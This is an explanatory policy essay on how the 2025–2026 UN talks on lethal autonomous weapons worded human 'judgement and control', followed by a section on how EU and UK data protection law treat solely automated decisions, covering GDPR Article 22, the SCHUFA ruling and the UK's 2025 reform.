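### "Mindful" control and embedded judgment

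Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, repeats the familiar complaint that "meaningful" is vague and proposes replacing it with "mindful". Holland Michel also objects that a military could have all the mechanisms of meaningful control, including a kill switch and a chain of command, without anyone being obliged to use them.

A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when they are too tired or stressed to make a good decision. Designers can encourage this with, for example, an interface that makes the user check other sources for civilians near a target before it accepts an approval. Investigators could later ask whether the user had met a reasonable standard of mindfulness. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has similarly suggested the term "meaningful human deliberation", which keeps the disputed word "meaningful".

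The proposal improves on the US directive in one respect, by requiring people to use their judgment and not just to have the opportunity. But Holland Michel's claim that the standard is measurable seems optimistic, because an inspector can check whether the interface forced a second look but can hardly check whether the operator was paying attention. Mindfulness also doesn't give anyone the power to act once the munition's link is down. Holland Michel accepts that it may be too late to change the term, but suggests at least using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful.

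Under the idea of embedded judgment, by contrast, decisions that people build into a weapon or a plan before anyone launches it count as human judgment. Lena Trabucco makes a similar argument about design and planning.

Better decisions at those stages can prevent a lot of harm, but they can't replace a judgment about each attack. The engineer who defines what a radar looks like to the software can't judge whether destroying a particular radar justifies the risk to a bus nearby at the time. Article 36 made a similar point about the British doctrine note, which treated proportionality as a problem that software might one day solve. The group argued that the proportionality rule depends on a human who makes a moral choice and could have chosen otherwise.

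### The case for constructive ambiguity

Some supporters of "meaningful human control" see its vagueness as useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "constructive ambiguity", a term they take from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. States had failed to agree on what makes a weapon autonomous, but "meaningful human control" let them discuss what humans should do. Delegates could follow that discussion without technical knowledge, and governments could join it without first giving up their positions. According to Roff's essay, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept" designed to bring states to the negotiating table.

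The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to governments with very different views. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise such control when they plan an attack, even if the weapon then chooses targets on its own. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure such control.

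Holland Michel blames the same vagueness for much of the later deadlock, because governments spent years arguing over what "meaningful" meant. This probably overstates the word's importance. Governments disagree about whether a human must approve each target, and a clearer phrase would have exposed that disagreement sooner without resolving it. The United States also objects to "control", which is not the word Holland Michel wants to replace.

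Ambiguity does more harm in a final text than in an opening proposal. If a treaty required meaningful human control without defining it, the Netherlands could join believing that planning is enough, and another state could join believing that a person must approve every strike. The munition in the valley could then be lawful for one state and unlawful for the other under the same sentence. The compromise wording in the later UN drafts replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which also needs a definition.

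## Human judgement and control in the UN weapons talks

CCW members decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 their formal expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which used the word "control" only in the phrase "chain of human command and control". The word then became central to the drafts, and by September 2026 delegates were arguing about which other words should appear alongside it.

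### From responsibility to control

Two of the 2019 principles dealt directly with the human role. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Under the other, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. The Lieber Institute notes that the United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since.

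Both principles are easy to satisfy. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search a valley for radars is responsible for what it hits, and has interacted with it by setting the limits of the search area. Neither principle requires that anyone be able to stop the munition from attacking a radar if there is a bus beside it.

The principle on interaction also listed factors that determine how much interaction is enough, such as the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon. Britain's Ministry of Defence expressed a similar idea in its 2022 policy paper on defence AI. It called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean setting a system's operating limits in advance.

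The UN drafts combined "appropriate" with firmer nouns. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, proposed the rolling text during the group's second session in 2024. Its phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" joined "judgement", the United States' preferred noun, to "control", which campaigners prefer, and the adjective left room to argue about how much of either a situation needs. Reaching Critical Will, a feminist disarmament programme, lists the chair's background paper on the phrase in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025. Even so, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

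In the December 2025 version, a list of measures gave the phrase most of its meaning. The GGE on LAWS text called on states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. This would rule out leaving software to determine whether a strike was lawful, though the text did not specify which human had to judge this, or when. Another measure was meant to keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". For example, a munition sent to attack radars in one valley could not add radars in the next valley to its targets on its own.

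A Reuters report carried by ThePrint shows that "context appropriate" was still in the draft in March 2026. By July the main phrase no longer included it. According to Norway's delegate, the July draft report instead explained that the phrase did not always require a person to control the weapon directly and continuously. Little was probably lost, because the adjective had never set a minimum and the new explanation at least ruled out one reading. But Norway's delegate also acknowledged that some governments saw in the phrase "the hallmark of a new legal standard", which they wanted to avoid.

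### "Control and human judgment"

Pakistan explained in September 2025 how it distinguished human judgement from human control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. In Pakistan's account, human judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its target or method.

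In the valley, deciding that a radar is worth the risk to people nearby is judgement, while the boundary, the time limit and the radio link are means of control. If the link fails and an observer on a hill then sees a bus pull up beside a radar, the operator can judge that the strike would now be wrong but cannot prevent it.

Early in the final session, the chair changed the wording to put control before judgement. Pakistan's delegate objected that judgement should come first, because it determines what the law requires and control then makes it effective. According to the United Nations transcript, Japan's delegate agreed with that order but still supported the new wording.

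The United Kingdom defended the change. Its delegate argued that states control their forces and equipment in many ways, and that "human mechanisms of control" are only some of them. For example, a geographic limit in a munition's software restrains it even when nobody is monitoring it. On this view, only the judgement applying the law has to be human. The position is coherent, but a person also chose the geographic limit, and Pakistan's delegate made this point by saying that "there is no other actor who would do these things."

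Norway's delegate called the older formula "already a major concession" and worried that the reversal would play down the human role at a time when militaries can delegate more and more tasks to machines. Yet Norway, Canada, Greece and Panama were all prepared to accept the new order, provided that the rest of the paragraph made clear what people had to do. The next sentence therefore mattered more than the order of the words, and there were three main proposals for it:

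- **The chair's.** Human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with international humanitarian law.
- **Ireland's, as amended by Norway.** Human beings must make the judgements needed to determine that the use complies with the law, and "must retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments", including when changing circumstances require a reassessment.
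- **Israel's.** Human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use will comply with international humanitarian law.

The chair's version seems to let a commander satisfy the requirement with one determination before launch. Pakistan's delegate saw a problem with the word "provided": a state could discharge its duty by determining in good faith that the munition will comply, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to restrain the weapon afterwards. The determination would then replace control instead of being the reason for it.

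Israel's version is looser still because it leaves out the determination, and so requires little beyond lawful use. Israel's delegate feared that the chair's sentence could require a human decision for each specific use, and argued that people can also exercise judgement earlier, through design, operating limits and mission planning.

The Irish and Norwegian version is the most demanding. Singapore's delegate thought it implied constant human control, which would be impossible for an air defence system with seconds to react. Norway's delegate replied that a person would only have to be able to apply a judgement when the law requires one. For the air defence system, that could be before activation. The valley case is harder, because the facts can change in half an hour and a commander with a dead radio link cannot act on a new judgement.

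By 3 September the chair had circulated a revised draft. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, welcomed the draft's recognition that "control is exercised by human beings", according to that day's United Nations transcript. That wording partly answers the worry about machines controlling themselves. Pakistan's delegate still said the paragraph needed work.

The same draft added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on the factors that people should consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that this could turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". The law of war already requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, which means that commanders must do everything they can. In the draft, however, "feasible" qualifies a list of factors to consider, so it can also excuse a commander who did not consider them because of time pressure.

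### The American alternative

At the start of 2026, the United States opposed the word "control". In March its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, arguing that this phrase fitted both existing law and the flexible standard in the Pentagon's weapons directive. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the United States also argued that too much attention to technical control can obscure the accountability of commanders and operators.

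Good faith describes the commander rather than the weapon, as does care, which Pakistan's delegate distinguished from capacity. A commander who sincerely trusts a munition with faulty software has acted in good faith. The American phrase reflects the sound principle that investigators should judge commanders on what they could know at the time, but it works better as a rule about blame than as a rule about what a weapon must allow people to do.

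By September the American position had softened a little. Pakistan's delegate recalled a US proposal that human beings give effect to their judgements "through direct or indirect control", including through measures they take before using the weapon. Israel's delegate described a further American proposal that people consider the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available. The United States had thus accepted the word "control" and moved its qualifier into the paragraph on context. Moving "human" away from "control" may have made the word easier to accept.

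Support for "human control" does not necessarily mean support for new international rules, as Russia's position shows. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called "human control" over these weapons an important element in ensuring compliance with the law. But the delegate wanted each state to decide what form the control takes and saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

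| Text | Words for the human role | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guiding principles | "Human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction" | Interaction should ensure lawful use |
| December 2025 rolling text | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | It "is needed", and states "should ensure" it through listed measures |
| July 2026 draft report | "Human judgement and control" | A requirement, but not for constant direct control |
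| Chair's proposal, early September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Direct or indirect control, provided people determine that the use will be lawful |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | A requirement, to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" |

The last row follows the chair's presentation of the report, which also mentioned specifying how people exercise control and judgement. Human Rights Watch complains that the report narrowed the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The chair's phrase is slightly broader. Norway's delegate understood a nearly identical American formula to include human rights law to the extent it applies in armed conflict.

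### The safeguards that disappeared

Hankyoreh 21 compared the rolling text of 5 June 2026 with the final report, published on 14 September, and found that many safeguards were missing. Including the December 2025 version in the comparison leads to a slightly different conclusion.

| Safeguard | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Present | Absent |
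| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Present | Present | Absent |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Present | Present | Absent |
| Human approval for changes to mission parameters | Present | Present | Absent |
| Ban on making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Present | Present | Absent |
| Review of significant modifications | Present | Present | Absent |

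The four terms in the top row were new. Mexico's delegate welcomed their "introduction", according to a United Nations transcript from the talks. A researcher from the University of Nottingham, which took part as an observer, defined terms for delegates. Traceability means recording and keeping a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Predictability means being able to anticipate reliably how the system will perform under foreseeable conditions, and explainability means being able to understand its behaviour under those conditions.

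Hankyoreh 21 gives an example of why this matters. Designers might train a weapon to recognize fighters with rifles, but the software might learn to recognize people holding any long, thin object. It could then attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. Someone who understood how the software reached its results would have a better chance of finding the fault before the weapon was used in war.

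Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. It was reasonable to ask for definitions, but the objection was a weak reason to delete the terms once someone had defined them. Türkiye's delegate argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody was asking for that, and indeed the July draft called only for systems to be "adequately predictable and reliable", in the words of the ICRC's August paper.

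The draft of 3 September dropped explainability but kept the other three terms, and Chile's delegate complained about the change. The adopted report dropped those three as well. According to the chair, it still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. The December 2025 text had a similar provision, so on this point the talks ended roughly where they had been nine months earlier. The report does not provide for a record that investigators could use after a strike on the bus. Mun A-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that removing the terms weakened the basis for tracing what went wrong.

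The loss of the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects is clearer. The December 2025 text prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances. The United States objected that this duplicated another paragraph, which allowed the weapons to be used only in accordance with the law. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" and keep "limited". Its delegate argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, and that unexpected things happen all the time on the battlefield.

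Austria's delegate was baffled because the clause had long been in the draft and nobody had challenged it. The ICRC thought the clause reflected the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks and made that ban usable in practice.

The American objection is partly right. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. A general rule to obey the law covers this too, but it would also cover everything else in the report, so duplication can't explain why this clause in particular had to be removed. "Anticipated" was also the more useful half of the clause for a weapon that picks its own targets. The word didn't have to mean perfect foresight. Singapore's delegate, who was otherwise wary of demands on operators, wanted to keep it in the paragraph on control because the legal test is what people could expect beforehand.

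The reference to the number of engagements never set a figure. The ICRC, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt joined Norway in asking for the reference to be restored. The broader phrase "scale of operation" may still cover a cap on engagements, but Nigeria's delegate considered the explicit reference "a concrete and important operational safeguard".

The clause on mission parameters seems to have stayed in the text until the last evening. Israel had wanted to drop the requirement for a human to carry out or authorize changes, and to prohibit only changes that would violate the law, because updates can be lawful without a person's involvement at that moment. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to the United Nations transcript. Hankyoreh 21 lists the clause among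 those missing from the published report. With the clause, only a person could enlarge the munition's valley, while without it the software could do so if the result was lawful.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing and acquisition after the disagreement over "shall" and "should". Delegates from Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and Germany regretted the removal, and Germany's ambassador called these issues "an integral part" of any future negotiations. A requirement for legal reviews remained, but without the specific duty to review modifications. That duty matters for software because an update can change which objects a weapon recognizes without changing its hardware.

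Human Rights Watch also reports that the text no longer refers to design, development or ethical considerations. Two other limits were already missing before September. The ICRC asked the group to prohibit weapons that people trigger by their presence, because it could hardly imagine realistic situations in which these would not threaten civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, and cited the December 2025 version as a precedent, though that version used the looser term "military objects".

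It is unclear whether the remaining measures are mandatory. Canada's delegate did not regard them as "existing or cumulative obligations", and Israel's delegate called them practical tools for specific circumstances. The ICRC and Egypt insisted that they were not optional. Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory but eventually accepted an introduction that left the question open, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

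### Which weapons the words cover

These clauses apply only to weapons that meet the definition. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if together they are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. They must be able to do so without intervention by a human operating the system, and "in a way that results in loss of life".

Despite its words about loss of life, the paragraph covers a munition designed to destroy radars, because the munition can also kill people nearby. On 4 September the chair recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows, so a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The Nottingham researcher objected to a similar emphasis on death in the previous day's draft, because the law of war also protects civilian objects.

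The paragraph makes an exception when people have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves, much as the 2023 US directive does for semi-autonomous weapons.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success. Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". An earlier draft, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper on target selection, referred to "functionally integrated technological components". Sari reads that wording as limiting the definition to parts the weapon needs to work. On this reading, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it.

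The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because modern forces connect many sensors, computers and weapons in networks. The sensor that finds a target may change from one day to the next, software elsewhere may confirm the target, and any of several weapons may attack it. These parts work together although nobody designed them as one system. Together with the word "capable", the new phrase might therefore extend the definition to equipment that merely could contribute to an autonomous attack, and states might have to review the legality of that equipment.

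Sari leaves open whether this breadth is a flaw, but it could be useful for human oversight. Software that only proposes targets to a person remains outside the definition, because a human intervenes before the attack. But if the same software feeds its proposals directly to an autonomous weapon, the new wording makes it harder for a state to claim that the software is a separate product, exempt from the clause on control and judgement.

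China has long favoured a much narrower definition. In a 2018 paper for the group, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it was concerned about:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention and control during the entire task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn and expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations.

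A later Chinese paper used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Few militaries would want such a weapon. The valley munition lacks at least two of the five characteristics, since its operator can call it off while the link works, and it does not teach itself new tasks. A ban limited to weapons with all five would add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

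Britain also used to define autonomous weapons narrowly. A 2017 doctrine publication reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the government could promise never to build autonomous weapons while developing ones that find their own targets. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that Britain was out of step with other governments. For those who want rules, paragraph 25 improves on these definitions, and China joined the consensus on it.

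### No new standard

Türkiye made its agreement conditional on a long statement for the record. Its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" did not "establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

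One state's statement doesn't bind the others, but any government can cite it later to argue that the report changed nothing. That argument is easier to make because the report, according to the chair, recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Türkiye called qualifiers of this kind essential to its consent.

The ICRC and Türkiye agree that the standard is not new, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. The ICRC's delegate told the group that existing law requires people to control the effects of a weapon in each specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself. The ICRC infers that states must already be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" what their weapons do, and that the listed measures are therefore a minimum. Türkiye concludes that the wording adds nothing to whatever obligations a state already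 has.

If the ICRC is right, a military that launches the munition without being able to anticipate its effects is already breaking the law, and deleting the clause doesn't change that. But a government that disagrees can now point out that negotiators deleted an explicit prohibition. That would be weak legal evidence, since the negotiators gave several different reasons for the deletion, but a clear clause would have prevented the argument.

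### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing, and by September 76 states wanted to negotiate binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote rather than consensus, has passed resolutions on these weapons since 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). These resolutions show which way most governments lean, but they cannot oblige any country to accept limits on weapons.

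Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, had proposed on 23 October that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. CCW protocols are treaties, so either plan would have produced a legally binding agreement. Midway through the conference, the number of states supporting such an agreement reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

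The proposal then shrank from one version to the next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the sequence between Friday afternoon and half past three on Saturday morning:

1. Negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify and codify existing law.
2. A plain "protocol".
3. "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol".
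4. "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. A mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. A mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the fifth version. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

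A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But that mandate specified a convention, while this one specifies only an instrument, which could be a political declaration. Losing "protocol" was therefore more serious than losing "negotiate". Omitting "prohibitions and restrictions" weakened the mandate further, because an instrument without either could consist entirely of advice.

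Campaigners strongly criticised the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk while militaries are already deploying the technology. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to look for rules outside the CCW.

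Others saw progress, at least in September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced that 128 states had reached consensus and called it "an important step". The United Kingdom called it a significant milestone, and the chair called it "a monumental result". The Dutch ran the talks, so they had a stake in the outcome being seen as progress. Consensus here means only that none of the 128 states objected. Norway supported the package but described it as a "razor-thin landing zone". Austria found the package well below expectations and blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations, but still thought the shared understanding was "no minor feat".

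The talks have advanced since the group's 2023 mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. States now have a mandate to write the instrument itself, and a common description of the weapons, which they had lacked for a decade. But these advances do not yet change what a commander has to do before launching a munition, and on that question the campaigners have the better case. The text that everyone could accept omits a prohibition that had long been in the draft, as well as several of the practical measures that would have set out how the commander should comply.

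The expert group will work on the document until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Russia and the United States, which both argue that existing law is enough, can each block that recommendation.

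## Solely automated decisions and meaningful human involvement

The UN weapons talks have yet to produce a binding rule on the human role, but European data protection law has had one since 1978. The early data laws limited what an organisation could decide about a person by machine alone, whereas the weapons texts concern what people must add when a machine does part of the work.

### From "seul fondement" to Article 22

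Under France's 1978 data protection act, a court could not base a decision that involved assessing human behaviour on automated processing that profiled the person. For administrative and private decisions of this kind, the processing could not be the "seul fondement" (sole basis). A judge therefore could not use a computed profile even as one consideration among several, while a bank or a ministry could use it if it also had another basis for the decision.

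Article 15 of the EU's 1995 directive turned the rule for administrative and private decisions into an individual right. Countries had to give everyone the right "not to be subject to a decision" that significantly affected them and was "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate them, for instance their creditworthiness or performance at work. There were exceptions for decisions authorised by a law that also protected the person's interests, and for decisions made when entering into or performing a contract. Under the contract exception, the organisation had to either grant the person's request or provide safeguards, such as a chance to give their point of view. A bank could therefore approve a loan automatically without safeguards, but needed them to refuse one automatically.

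A right "not to be subject to" an automated decision can mean that organisations must not make such decisions, or only that people can object to them. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, people who wanted to prevent automated decisions had to object to the organisation in writing.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept both the ambiguous right and the word "solely". It covers any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision in three cases:

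- The decision is "necessary" for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person explicitly consents.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person "obtain human intervention", express their point of view and contest the decision. Further restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The contract exception became narrower than in the 1995 directive, because automation now had to be necessary for the contract and not just happen in the course of making it. The explicit right to human intervention was also new. But organisations could now rely on consent as an exception, which the directive had not allowed.

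### The token human

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes part in a bank's decision on an application, the applicant loses both the restriction on automated decisions and the right to have a human review a refusal. Read literally, the article gives banks an incentive to have an employee click "confirm" on automated decisions.

While redrafting the directive in 1992, the European Commission warned that a machine's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight. But someone who defers to the output still takes part in the decision, so the word "solely" does not obviously cover that case.

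The EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2017 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Its oversight of the decision has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

Suppose the loan software refuses an applicant whose income fell last year because of parental leave. An employee who sees only the score and a "confirm" button can't discover this, so the refusal still falls under Article 22 after they click. It also still falls under Article 22 if the employee reads the whole file but has no power to override the score. The refusal falls outside the article only if the employee can see why the income fell, understands that the score ignores the reason, and is free to grant the loan anyway.

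It is hard to prove that a human reviewer is only a token. If a bank's employees never overturn a refusal based on a credit score, they may be rubber-stamping, or the score may be very accurate. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this kind of question in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic, and it ruled in favour of several drivers.

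The word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22, though, and the guidelines do not bind courts.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A bank can also buy its scores from another company. That company can then argue that it only supplied information, while the bank argues that its employee made the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

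A lender had refused the applicant a loan because of information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, SCHUFA treated the details as secret and described the data it used only in general terms. Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so the applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA had itself taken an automated decision.

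The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating how likely someone is to repay. The calculation is automated because it is profiling, and it significantly affects the applicant because a poor score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

The court also reasoned, on practical grounds, that Article 22 might protect nobody if only the lender's refusal counted, because the lender could say its employee had made the decision and the agency could say the lender had. The applicant would also have trouble getting an explanation, since the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

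The judgment also settled the old ambiguity about the right. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A system like Britain's in 1998, in which people had to object first, would not comply.

Suppose the bank in the example buys its scores from an agency and refuses everyone below a cut-off. Despite the employee's click, the agency has taken an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency must comply, not just the lender. This is awkward for the agency because it may have no contract with the applicant and would have to collect consent from people it never deals with.

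The main uncertainty is how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A score would probably be a decision if the bank applies a strict cut-off, but not if an adviser treats it as one topic in a long interview. The agency may not know how its customers use its scores. If the bank calculates its own scores, only one organisation is involved, and the main issue is again whether the employee's review is meaningful. A court could still apply the idea of strong reliance and ask how much the outcome depended on the score, rather than whether a person was present.

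According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

### The UK's 2025 reform

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own law after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively.

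| Subject | Old Article 22 | New Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "solely" | No definition | "No meaningful human involvement" |
| Significant decisions using ordinary data | Forbidden unless a contract makes automation necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Significant decisions using sensitive data | Forbidden without explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Much the same restriction |
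| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Ministers' powers | Adding safeguards for decisions that a law authorises | Also specifying what counts as meaningful involvement |

The act in the top row puts into law the regulators' response to token human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision is "reached by means of profiling". This resembles the European court's test of strong reliance, and an employee who clicks "confirm" beside a score would probably not count as meaningfully involved. But the act does not specify whether an agency's score can itself be a decision, and British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the judgment came after Brexit.

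The second row shows how the consequences of failing the test have changed. Under the old article, the law prohibited the decision of a bank with token reviewers unless the bank could rely on an exception. Under the new articles, the decision is usually lawful, but the bank owes the applicant the safeguards. The act defines human involvement more clearly but weakens the consequence of leaving it out. Most loan applicants are now guaranteed human intervention only after a refusal, and only if they ask for it.

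The general restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data. It would not cover a score based on income and repayment history. It could apply if the software also read the applicant's bank statements, because payments to a clinic could reveal something about their health. The act also bars solely automated decisions that rely on its new list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime.

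Ministers could use the power in the last row to make regulations under which a click alone never counts as meaningful involvement, or under which a ten-second check always does. Parliament has to approve such regulations, but it can't amend them as it could a bill.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton considers the regulator's expectations clearer than before. Erskine-Fox sums up the regulator's approach as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

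*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes human review that determines whether a decision counts as solely automated from human review that organisations must provide under data protection law. It says both should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". Timeliness matters more now that review often follows the decision. If a mortgage application is refused, an employee's careful review three months later may come too late to save the applicant's house purchase.

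### Whether safeguards can replace the restriction

Supporters of the British reform want organisations to use automation where it is useful. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, automated decisions can be faster and more consistent, and the government thought the old rules were too complex. It wanted to make innovation easier while keeping safeguards against unfairness and discrimination.

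Another argument for the reform is that it reduces the incentive to employ token reviewers. The old article gave banks a strong reason to do so, because a decision that appeared to be human escaped its prohibition. Banks can now automate openly, and an applicant who gets an instant refusal and a proper appeal may be better off than one who waits a week for a reviewer to approve the refusal without examining it. But some of the incentive remains, because a bank that passes off a token reviewer as a real one still avoids the safeguards.

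The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that, except where sensitive data is used, the bill removed people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them "without meaningful human involvement". It also called the bill a missed opportunity to improve the safeguards.

Supporters are right that the safeguards survived, and the duty to inform people about decisions adds to them. But for most decisions the safeguards now replace the restriction they used to accompany. This matters for people who don't complain, because a prohibition protects even an applicant who never learns that software refused the loan, while a right to contest helps only those who know about it, have the time and can work out what went wrong. The critics therefore have the stronger case on legal protection.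 Whether applicants are worse off in practice depends partly on how many appeal and how often a reviewer changes the result.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases where the article already allows this.

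EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The rewording alone changes little, because a ban with three exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission limited to three cases. But it could influence judges, who tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might interpret the conditions of a permission more broadly.

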